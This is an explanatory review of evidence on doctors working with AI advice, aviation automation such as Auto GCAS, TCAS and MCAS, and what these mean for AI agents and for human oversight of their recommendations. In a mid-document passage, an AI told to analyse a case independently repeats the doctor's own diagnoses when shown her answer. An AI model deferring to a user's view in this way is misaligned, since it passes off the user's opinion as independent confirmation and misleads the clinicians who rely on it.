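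The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination scored 0.46 above people alone. When the AI outperformed people, the combination scored 0.54 below the AI alone. In one set of experiments with a common design, people classified 81 percent of bird photographs correctly, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. At detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55 percent accurate, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, restricting an AI to advice works best when the AI is weak, and sacrifices more performance as the AI overtakes its users.

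The kind of task mattered too. Choosing between fixed options produced losses (−0.27). Creating something, such as a text or an image, produced gains (0.19), though there were only 34 such results and the interval includes zero. Deciding whether to renew a prescription is a choice between fixed options, while drafting a letter to the patient is a creation task.

Most of the AI in those experiments is now old. The same researchers have since repeated their review for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. Only 171 of these results included a score for the AI alone.

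| Comparison | Studies from 2020 to mid-2023 | Generative AI, as of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The two sets have few studies in common, which makes the agreement between them more convincing. The intervals in the bottom row overlap, so the update doesn't show that combinations have become worse. The agents may also have made mistakes, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

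A more basic objection is that participants had little chance to learn how to work with the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 result. A typical study consisted of one session of about 30 tasks with no practice, and only ten of the 74 told participants the right answers. Compared with the better of the two alone, the combination tended to do worse without that feedback (−0.17) and slightly better with it (0.12), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The contrast was sharper when the AI explained its answers, with a loss of 0.31 where people got no feedback and a gain of 0.30 where they did, perhaps because feedback let people find out which explanations to believe.

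None of these studies varied feedback at random, so some other difference between them could explain the pattern. Feedback is also hard to supply in much of medicine. A radiologist who clears a scan may not learn for two years that she missed a cancer, if she ever does. Still, the objection is a good reason not to treat the average loss as fixed. The loss also has exceptions. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), which did not involve medicine, people working with the model GPT-4o outscored GPT-4o alone.

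### Trials with doctors

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Nikhil Agarwal and three colleagues, reports an experiment in which 180 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimates, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The clinical history improved the radiologists' average accuracy, but the AI's estimates did not, even though the AI alone was more accurate than most of them. The estimates made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was unsure.

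In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six written patient cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports median scores of 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. In a second trial, the same researchers tested 92 doctors on decisions about treatment and care. This time GPT-4 raised the doctors' scores, but they took longer on each case and did not outperform GPT-4 alone, according to *AI Consilium* (2026).

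One possible explanation was that doctors had no good way of working with a powerful tool. Everett, Bunning and colleagues therefore built a version of GPT-4 that analysed the case, listed where its answer and the doctor's agreed and disagreed, and criticised both (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, 2026). Some of the 70 doctors in the trial saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and the rest saw it afterwards. Doctors scored 75 percent unaided, 85 percent when the AI went first and 82 percent when it went second.

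The AI alone averaged 87 percent, not significantly different from the scores of the doctors who used it. Better design may therefore have closed most of the gap that Goh and colleagues found. But *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), the trial's preprint, reports that the AI's average comes from only 30 responses, five for each of six vignettes. With so few responses, the trial could have missed a difference of several points in either direction.

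A 2026 version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports the test with the most capable model so far. The researchers adapted 100 cases from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Specialists and other doctors rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how far the benefit outweighed the harm. In April 2026, 101 American generalists each wrote plans for six of the cases, two without AI, two with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. A plan scored well if it included the appropriate actions and left out the harmful ones, with serious errors counting most.

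Doctors wrote better plans when they had access to AI, but they still scored below leading models working alone. In the chat records, GPT-5.4 often suggested an appropriate action that the doctor then left out of her plan. Doctors who used the model averaged fewer than two exchanges per conversation. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own ideas, the combined plans would have outscored both the plans they actually wrote and GPT-5.4's suggestions in those conversations. The doctors evidently knew things that the model missed, so an advisory arrangement could in principle have beaten both.

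The scoring probably overstates the models' performance somewhat. It rewards completeness, and a doctor may not write down a follow-up visit that she takes for granted. Eight language models also drew up the list of possible actions, so it may have left out good ideas that only a doctor would have. The models were also unsafe to use unchecked. Their plans contained potentially severe errors in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, mostly because they omitted something important. Doing nothing would have been a potentially severe error in 37 percent.

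Few other trials are good enough to answer the question. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten peer-reviewed studies published by June 2025 that compared doctors with and without a language model. The review could pool only two for overall diagnosis and management scores. The average gain was about 5 percentage points, but the review estimated that the effect in a new setting might range from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41.

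### How correct advice goes to waste

A doctor advised by an accurate AI can do worse than the AI alone by rejecting its correct advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) collected the data needed to measure this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They asked 46 doctors working in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors answered, saw the AI's answer with links to its sources, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

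The researchers did not set out to compare the doctors with the AI, but their published counts make the comparison possible:

| First answers | Decisions | Correct after advice |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right, AI right | 473 | 467 |
| Doctor wrong, AI right | 171 | 110 |
| Doctor right, AI wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Doctor wrong, AI wrong | 44 | 0 |
| Total | 736 | 608 |

The AI was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 percent, about five points better than the advised doctors. The doctors corrected 31 of its wrong answers but wrongly overrode 67 of its correct ones. In 61 of those 67 cases, the doctor started with a wrong answer and either kept it or switched to another wrong one after seeing the correct answer. In the previous section's inequality, the AI's error rate (*e*) was 12.5 percent, the share of its errors that doctors caught (*c*) was 34 percent, and the share of its correct answers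 that they rejected (*w*) was 10 percent. With those numbers, review does more harm than good unless following a bad recommendation is at least twice as harmful as rejecting a good one.

When only the doctor or only the AI was right at first, it was the AI 78 percent of the time. A doctor with no other information should therefore have followed the AI whenever they disagreed. To do better, doctors had to recognise the 48 cases in which they were right and the AI was wrong. They had some ability to do this, since they changed their answers more often when the AI was right than when it was wrong. But in 17 of those 48 cases they switched from a correct answer to a wrong one, and accepting wrong advice can be more dangerous than it appears from these totals. The questions resembled an exam, and the AI ran on Llama 4 Scout, which was far from the strongest model available in 2026.

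Doctors can also misjudge what the AI's opinion adds to their own. Suppose a patient has a 10 percent chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 9. The doctor sees a shadow on the X-ray that is six times as likely in patients with pneumonia as in those without it. The odds become 6 to 9, a probability of 40 percent. An AI also estimates 40 percent because of the same shadow. Its estimate adds no new evidence, so the doctor should stay at 40 percent. If she treats it as independent evidence, she multiplies the odds by six again, gets 36 to 9 and concludes that the probability is 80 percent.

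Agarwal and colleagues found this kind of double counting among the radiologists they studied, who behaved as though the AI's information were independent of their own. The radiologists also gave the AI's estimates too little weight relative to their own impressions. These two mistakes don't reliably cancel out, because a doctor can give too much weight to an AI estimate that matches her own reading of an obvious shadow and too little to one that points to something she missed.

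The doctor's answer can also influence the AI's. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer. Yet when it received her answer along with the case, its own analysis contained all three of her diagnoses 48 percent of the time. When it went first, its analysis contained all three of a comparable doctor's diagnoses only 3 percent of the time. A doctor who answered before consulting the AI might therefore have mistaken a repetition of her own view for independent confirmation. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes the same tendency, which helps when the doctor is right and harms when she is wrong.

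These mechanisms may not account for every result. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors in their trial wrote poor prompts, held on to their first impressions or dismissed suggestions that contradicted them, but *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested none of these explanations. Some of the problem may not be specific to people. When Wu and colleagues had language models review one another's plans, the result improved only if a strong model made the final decision. Advice seems to be wasted whenever the weaker party makes that decision, whether that is a doctor or another model.

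### What written cases leave out

Some experts expect AI to do better without a doctor in charge. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, one article raises this prospect for five kinds of mental work in medicine. Two of its four authors hold commercial positions in autonomous care. But most of the evidence with an AI-alone arm comes from vignettes, which begin after someone has done much of the work of gathering the patient's information.

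The score for AI alone measures how well it reasons from written cases, in which someone has already gathered the relevant facts and thrown out many irrelevant ones. The same model might do much worse if it had to collect the information itself. A real patient may not mention her chest pain unless asked, or may say that she takes her tablets when she doesn't. A doctor can notice that she is short of breath, examine her and call her daughter. Wu and colleagues found that even on written cases, every model's performance fell when they changed details that should not have affected the recommendations.

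Vignettes may also underestimate how well doctors do with AI. Participants have no patient at risk, often have little experience with the tool and cannot follow a case over several days. Everett and colleagues paid participants up to $199 for an hour's work and described the findings as a source of hypotheses to test in clinics. A panel's score is also only a proxy for health, since a plan with nine of ten recommended actions may help the patient no more than one with seven.

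*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 routine visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health, a primary care chain in Nairobi, Kenya. Some clinicians had AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o that checked their notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal, which they were free to ignore. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it.

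This is much closer to real care than a vignette, and the advice came without anyone asking for it. But patients in the two groups were about equally likely to report later that they felt no better. The reviewers also judged written records, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the treatment. OpenAI, which made the model, helped run the study. Most importantly, no group received care from the AI alone, so the study only compares care with and without the AI's advice.

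### What the AI decided in the Swedish screening trial

Breast cancer screening offers much larger trials with real patients. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women either to this standard or to screening with AI support. The AI marked suspicious areas on the images and gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*.

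The AI thus decided how many radiologists read each mammogram, but it only advised on whether the mammogram showed cancer. At least one radiologist read every examination. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* notes that about 90 percent of examinations went to a single reader. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent.

Screening found 80.5 percent of cancers in the AI group and 73.8 percent in the other. In both groups, 98.5 percent of women without cancer received a negative result. Gommers and colleagues were mainly interested in interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings and tend to be more dangerous. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is 12 percent fewer, but the confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The researchers had planned only to show that AI support was not more than 20 percent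 worse, and they did.

This is strong evidence that radiologists can do at least as well with AI while reading far fewer images. However, it is limited to one country, one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). In a German study of 463,094 women, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists also detected more cancers with AI support (6.7 per 1,000 women) than without it (5.7). They chose when to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

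The Swedish trial had no AI-alone arm, but an earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing AI alone. Two radiologists and an AI read the same mammograms separately, and the radiologists did not see the AI's result. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus the AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, while the AI alone found 0.98 times as many. Both results counted as no worse than standard practice. Even when used alone, the AI only picked out examinations for radiologists to discuss, and they still decided which women to call back.

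In ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologist and the AI together may have done slightly better than the AI alone. One plausible reason is that they worked independently, and a suspicious finding from either was enough to start a discussion. The radiologist could not dismiss the AI's finding before anyone else considered it, or count the same evidence twice. That is an advantage over the usual form of advice, but someone has to examine the additional false alarms.

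### Giving doctors and AI separate cases

Agarwal and colleagues concluded from their experiment that unless radiologists could correct their mistakes in using AI estimates, the best policy would usually give a case to either the AI or a radiologist, and seldom to a radiologist with AI advice. Dividing cases this way could work even if neither was better overall.

In an invented set of 1,000 scans, 800 are routine and 200 are unusual. The AI reads 95 percent of the routine scans and 60 percent of the unusual ones correctly, while doctors read 90 and 80 percent correctly. Either alone would get 880 right. If the AI read every routine scan and doctors read every unusual one, they would get 760 + 160 = 920 right. Nobody can sort the scans perfectly, but even if 20 percent of each kind went to the wrong reader, the total would be 904.

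Sending some scans to doctors helps only if doctors are better than the AI at some identifiable group of cases. If the AI were better at every group, each scan sent to a doctor would lower the expected number of correct readings. The sorting also has to work, and an unusual scan that the AI is confidently wrong about won't be sent to a doctor. To find such errors, a hospital would need to check a random sample of the AI's cases, because doctors would otherwise never see them.

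Few experiments directly test dividing a task between people and AI. In the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, only three of the 106 experiments assigned them separate parts in advance. On average, these combinations beat the better of the two alone by 0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87. In the 2026 update, studies with some division of labour again had better results, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these studies may differ in other respects. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro said that organisations tend to overestimate the systems they already have and recommended randomised tests of people, AI and the combination.

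The Swedish screening trial only partly tested the idea of dividing cases between doctors and AI. The AI sorted the cases, and the riskiest went to more people, but a person still read every mammogram. If the AI handled some cases alone, its role in those cases would no longer be advisory, since nobody would approve its conclusions. Utah's refill pilot is moving towards this, with the AI renewing some prescriptions and referring others to a physician. Doctors who saw only unusual cases would also get less practice at routine ones, and research on colonoscopy suggests that this loss of practice deserves attention.

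Another option is to divide each case into stages. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), a Google study, tested a system that interviewed patients by text and drafted a diagnosis and a plan, but could not give patients individual medical advice. A supervising primary care doctor reviewed and edited the draft, then decided what to tell the patient. The study compared the AI with nurse practitioners, physician assistants and doctors who took histories under the same restriction. Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. Evaluators preferred the AI's interviews and summaries, and rated the final decisions higher when the supervising doctor oversaw the AI than when the supervising doctor oversaw the human clinicians.

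The human clinicians were not used to interviewing patients without giving advice, so the comparison probably understates how well they would do in normal practice. It also can't show by itself whether the supervising doctors improved the AI's drafts. To find out, evaluators would have to score each plan before and after the doctor edited it, and count how often the edits corrected errors and how often they introduced them.

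## What happened in aviation when automation acted instead of warning?

Medical trials have seldom let an AI act on its conclusions, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a machine does. Aviation has a longer record, because engineers have addressed some hazards first with warnings and later with systems that take over the controls. These systems follow fixed rules and are far simpler than today's AI models, but their designers still had to decide how much authority to give them.

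### Ground collisions in fighter aircraft

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. These accidents account for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force Magazine. A pilot may lose consciousness when a hard turn drains the blood from her brain, lose track of which way is up, or concentrate so hard on a target that she forgets the ground. A warning is useless to an unconscious pilot. A disoriented pilot may hear it and steer the wrong way, and a fixated one may not take it in.

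The US Air Force tried six different warning systems on the F-16, but the accident rate per flight hour did not change, Amy Burns of the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) told Air Force Magazine. The alarms often came so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off.

Warnings have to come early because a pilot needs time to notice them, decide what to do and pull up. But fighter pilots fly low on purpose. In tests, they flew towards the ground at many angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable, with about 1.5 seconds to spare. If a startled pilot needed two seconds to respond, a warning that gave her that long would go off on many passes she was about to complete safely, and a later warning would not give her enough time.

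The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) reacts almost instantly, so it can wait until after an alert pilot would normally have pulled up, taking control with only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds to spare. Its computer constantly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that moment and compares it with the highest ground ahead on a digital terrain map. When the predicted path touches that ground, the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity (Fabara, 2012, *Keeping the warfighter safe*). It then returns control to the pilot. Because the computer tests the escape path and not just the current course, it does not intervene in a steep dive while there is still room to pull out.

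The designers gave the system three rules, which Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* lists in order of priority as do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Under the first rule, the system must not exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot or put them in danger. Under the second, it must leave pilots free to fly low, use weapons and keep close formation. Preventing collisions is the system's purpose, but it comes last because pilots can turn off a system that endangers or hinders them, and it can't prevent collisions while it is off.

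Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots for *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* and found that the lack of false alarms did most to win their trust. The pilots also trusted the system more because its recovery was a manoeuvre they already knew, and because two arrows on their display moved together as the system came close to acting. Lyons and colleagues warned that pilots might come to trust the system too much and use the arrows to fly closer to the ground, but the interviews don't show how often this happens.

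Pilots also wanted the final say over their aircraft. In early tests they could override the autopilot at any point in the recovery, but this made the recovery less effective. Mark Skoog, who worked on the tests, said that a pilot who pushed the controls the wrong way for 0.3 seconds could lose hundreds of feet, according to a hazard catalogue from the Dutch aerospace centre NLR. Engineers therefore stopped pilots from rolling or turning the aircraft during a recovery, so that a confused pilot could not spoil the manoeuvre by accident. Pilots could still pull up harder, or end the recovery with a switch on the control stick.

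### What the saves show

Shapiro reports that the main test programme, which ended in 2010, included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. Fabara puts the number of recoveries above 2,000, perhaps because that figure includes some that pilots started themselves. Zero failures in 1,670 trials is still statistically compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 1 in 560, and the rate could be higher if the trials did not resemble real emergencies.

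Auto GCAS entered service in 2014. One student pilot passed out in a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity, and his jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet. His instructor shouted "Two recover" over the radio three times, but the student was unconscious and couldn't respond. Auto GCAS then pulled the aircraft out of the dive. Shapiro writes that the student had less than four seconds to live.

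As of 2 December 2026, the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) attributes this count to the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli arm, which is selling the system to Israel. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page gives the same figures. In 2012, the Air Force expected the system to save ten people and 14 aircraft over the remaining life of its F-16s, so it has already saved more people than forecast and nearly as many aircraft.

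Deciding what counts as a save requires judgment, because pilots often wake up and help. In Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year*, the Air Force Safety Center said that in 2020 two pilots had regained consciousness during the automatic pull-up but would have acted too late on their own. A count of saves also leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent. AFRL, which helped develop the system, quotes one of its own experts as saying it has "essentially solved" ground collisions on the Air Force's newer F-16s. No one ran a randomised trial, but there is a strong case that acting worked better than warning, because six warning systems had left the accident rate unchanged and an unconscious pilot has no other way to recover.

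Engineers had a working automatic ground collision avoidance system in the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme, which delayed the benefit. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the accident analysis he had received lacked denominators, such as hours flown. When he added them, he saw that most deaths in fighters occurred because pilots were incapacitated or reacted too slowly. Some air forces are still waiting for the system. After a Taiwanese F-16 crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan pressed the United States to install the system sooner, but installation had slipped from 2026 to 2028, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). The newspaper does not report the cause of the crash, so the system might not have prevented it.

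### The same idea in a light aircraft

A system that rarely interferes with fighter pilots may often interfere with other pilots. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, tested a version that NASA had designed and tuned for light aircraft. It prevented a collision in 98.5 percent of more than 60,000 simulated emergencies. But using recorded data from over 8,000 real flights, they found that it would have taken control needlessly on more than 30 percent of them, especially near airports, where aircraft have to approach the ground.

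A light-aircraft pilot with this version might well switch it off, as fighter pilots did with their alarms. Hook and colleagues concluded that it needed more tuning, but they did not reject the idea. Large aircraft raise other difficulties. Burns told Air Force Magazine that a heavily loaded transport plane might need to turn away from a mountain instead of climbing over it. Aviation Today (2018) reported that Boeing and Airbus said they had no near-term plans to put such a system on airliners.

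### Mid-air collisions

The obstacle in a mid-air collision is another aircraft, which may itself turn, climb or descend. AFRL developed an automatic system to keep fighters from hitting each other, but as of about 2021 it had no suitable data link for sharing their positions. Airliners have long used a partly advisory system called TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System). It tracks the radio signals of nearby aircraft and, if one comes too close, instructs the pilots to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. The pilots then fly the manoeuvres by hand.

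On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo jet were on course to collide near Überlingen in southern Germany. A single air traffic controller in Zurich was covering two workstations, and maintenance work had disabled some of his equipment, including a visual collision warning. He noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructed them to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the DHL crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

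TCAS's instructions would probably have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed them. The Russian crew had less than a minute to choose between TCAS and the controller, and German investigators found that the rules on which took priority were incomplete and partly contradictory. The controller did not know what TCAS had advised. A similar conflict had almost caused a collision between two Japanese airliners the year before.

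The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets aviation standards, then clarified that pilots should follow TCAS even if a controller contradicts it. Pilots still moved the controls, but they had much less freedom to reject the advice. Binding machine advice can therefore remove most of a person's discretion even when the machine has no authority to act.

From 2009, starting with the A380, Airbus offered a function that lets the autopilot fly the TCAS manoeuvre, which pilots had previously flown by hand. The pilots can still disconnect it and take over. A startled pilot may respond late or climb more sharply than necessary, which could bring the aircraft close to a third one. The autopilot avoids both errors, but it would also carry out a faulty instruction. Mid-air collisions between airliners are too rare for accident counts to show whether the function has made flying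 safer.

### A faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX to make it handle like earlier 737s when its nose was high. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. It activated based on readings from a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

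On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the active sensor gave a reading about 20 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots repeatedly brought it back up until they lost control. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019 after another false sensor reading. The two accidents killed 346 people.

Boeing's safety analysis relied on the pilots as the fallback, assuming they would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. But the Lion Air crew had several alarms to deal with, and their manual did not describe MCAS. The day before the crash, another crew on the same aircraft had met the same fault, cut power to the motor that moved the tail, and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also cut the power, but at high speed they could not turn the wheel meant for moving the tail by hand. They switched the power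 back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

A narrow job and fixed rules are not enough to make automatic action safe, since MCAS had both and was still unsafe. It acted on a faulty reading from one sensor when an accurate reading was available from the other. Boeing's redesign compares the two sensors and keeps MCAS off if they disagree. It also limits MCAS to pushing the nose down once each time it rises too high, and the pilots can always counter that push with the control column.

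Auto GCAS and MCAS also relied on people differently. A fighter pilot is already flying when Auto GCAS takes control, and she gets the aircraft back in a steady climb. The 737 pilots had to diagnose an unexpected malfunction and take over while MCAS was making the situation worse. In what researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem, someone who has been watching automation, or did not know it was running, may understand too little of what is happening to take over well.

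### Experiments on the degree of automation

A 2014 meta-analysis looked for this problem in 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation, mostly in simulated tasks such as flying and process control. It used a correlation called Kendall's tau, which is +1 if a measure always rises with more automation and −1 if it always falls. Tau measures how consistent a trend is, not how large the effect is.

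| Measure | Average correlation with the degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 |
| Performance when people must take over after a breakdown | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rate it themselves | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |

More automation tended to help people while it worked but leave them worse prepared when it broke down. The reduction in workload fell just short of statistical significance, while the loss of awareness was barely significant. Results varied a lot between experiments, and in two of the 11 that measured awareness, people were more aware with more automation.

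The trade-off looked sharpest where automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. Across the six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the correlation with routine performance was +0.68. The correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of the six measured this, so the evidence that this boundary is special is weak. One plausible explanation is that people have to keep track of the situation to choose their own actions, but can stop doing so when they receive a recommendation.

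If the boundary is real, many advisory limits are on the wrong side of it because they let the AI recommend an action. A doctor whose AI recommends renewing a prescription may be nearly as unprepared for it to fail as if it had sent the prescription itself. A stricter limit that withheld the recommendation would make her work out the decision herself, but would lose some of the benefit when the AI works well.

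Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that any of this applies to complex workplaces. Only four of the 18 experiments used participants who were not students, and one of those four tested military personnel on a task outside their expertise. With more automation, routine performance was better in one of the four, worse in another and no different in the other two. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator, more automation of procedures did not change routine performance, and the operators became more aware of the situation.

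Jamieson and Skraaning also question ranking automation by degree, arguing that models based on such rankings have predicted too little to guide the design of safety-critical systems. A US Federal Aviation Administration working group found that several airlines had tried to define a simple hierarchy of automation levels for their pilots but dropped it because pilots combine autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in many ways.

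Their objection weakens the case for applying the averages to a hospital or a cockpit, but it does not show that experts are immune to the out-of-the-loop problem. This is because only one of the four experiments, with air traffic controllers, measured how participants coped after a breakdown, and it found no effect. A hospital that wants to know how its doctors would cope should switch the AI off during a realistic simulation and test them.

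### How far this applies to AI agents

Automation that acted directly had the clearest advantage when people had too little time to respond, the machine had a narrow task, its sensors could measure the hazard reliably, and engineers had tested a safe fallback. Auto GCAS met all four conditions. MCAS had a narrow task, but a single faulty sensor could trigger it, and its fallback depended on pilots responding as Boeing assumed they would. These conditions come from a few cases whose outcomes are already known, so they are a reasonable but unproven guide.

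General-purpose agents face situations too urgent for human approval much less often than aircraft automation does. An agent that books travel or edits a company's records can usually wait a minute for approval. There are exceptions, such as an agent defending a computer network while an intruder is copying files. But the need for speed alone is a weak reason to let an agent act without approval, because a wrong action would also happen too fast for anyone to stop.

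A general-purpose agent also has a much broader range of tasks. Auto GCAS performs one manoeuvre, which engineers could test more than a thousand times. An agent may receive a request that nobody has tested and combine its tools in a new way to carry it out. A good record on thousands of other requests gives some reassurance, but less than the same number of tests of a single manoeuvre.

Many of the hazards an AI agent must avoid are hard to measure. A fighter jet's computer can compare the jet's predicted path with a map of the ground, but an agent has no such map to check whether an email will offend a customer or whether an old file still matters to someone. It has to judge this from context, and the misunderstanding that leads it to propose a bad action may also lead it to rate the action as safe. A second model could check the proposal, but it would add little if it tended to make the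 same mistakes, just as a second sensor is no use if both fail in the same way.

Agents also have no fallback that works in every task, equivalent to levelling the wings and climbing. Stopping is often safe, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database could leave some records in the old system and some in the new one. Developers can build a fallback for a particular task by keeping a backup and testing that they can restore it. A backup can restore a database, but it can't recover a payment that the recipient has already spent.

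Some steps meet the conditions even when the whole job does not. A bank could let an agent that investigates suspicious payments freeze a card for an hour, because stolen money moves quickly, the freeze is a single well-defined action, and staff can lift it. The bank would still need a good measure of fraud, since frequent needless freezes would leave customers unable to pay. Closing a customer's account is slower to undo and rarely urgent, so the agent could recommend it and leave the decision to staff.

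## Does the person who receives the advice still decide?

Suppose the bank's agent recommends closing a customer's account and an employee has the final say. Whether she uses her authority to refuse depends largely on what information she sees, how long she has to decide, and what happens to her if she is wrong.

### How a recommendation becomes a decision

The agent has read 400 payments and shows the employee the six most suspicious. She doesn't see the regular rent and wages that might have changed her mind. The agent ranks closing the account above freezing it or calling the customer, and fills in the form to match. She can agree with one click, but to disagree she has to open the file, find a reason and type it in.

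Small obstacles like this can change what people do. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help and were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. The timing of the advice matters too. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, even physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view.

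The employee has seven hours to finish 200 cases, or about two minutes for each. Researchers disagree about whether time pressure worsens automation bias, according to a review of earlier work in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). But even an alert employee can't read 400 payments in two minutes.

She also has more to fear from disagreeing. If she closes an innocent customer's account, she can point to the recommendation, but if she keeps a fraudster's account open, her decision to overrule the system is on record. After a few hundred sound recommendations, opening the file starts to look like a waste of time, and she approves the next recommendation without reading the file. This loss of attention after many requests is called approval fatigue.

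### What doctors do with wrong advice

Researchers measuring automation bias need cases in which the advice is wrong, and need to know what people would have decided without it. One strict measure counts how often someone starts with the right answer and then switches to the machine's wrong one. Many studies use looser measures, which makes their numbers hard to compare.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found some of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 percent.

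Training doctors to use AI doesn't reliably prevent this. In 2025, researchers in Pakistan ran the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that included checking a language model's output. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

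Doctors whose advice included planted errors scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, while doctors who received good advice on every case scored 84.9 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The advice was wrong in only half of the first group's cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the rest, the loss on the affected cases was about 28 points. The gap probably overstates how far the errors misled people, because even a doctor who ignored them completely would have lacked the good advice that the other group had on those cases.

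*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations that thirteen Spanish family doctors held with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced diagnoses in every consultation, but a random draw determined whether the doctor saw them. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8 percent of the cases where they could see it and in 38.8 percent of those where they couldn't.

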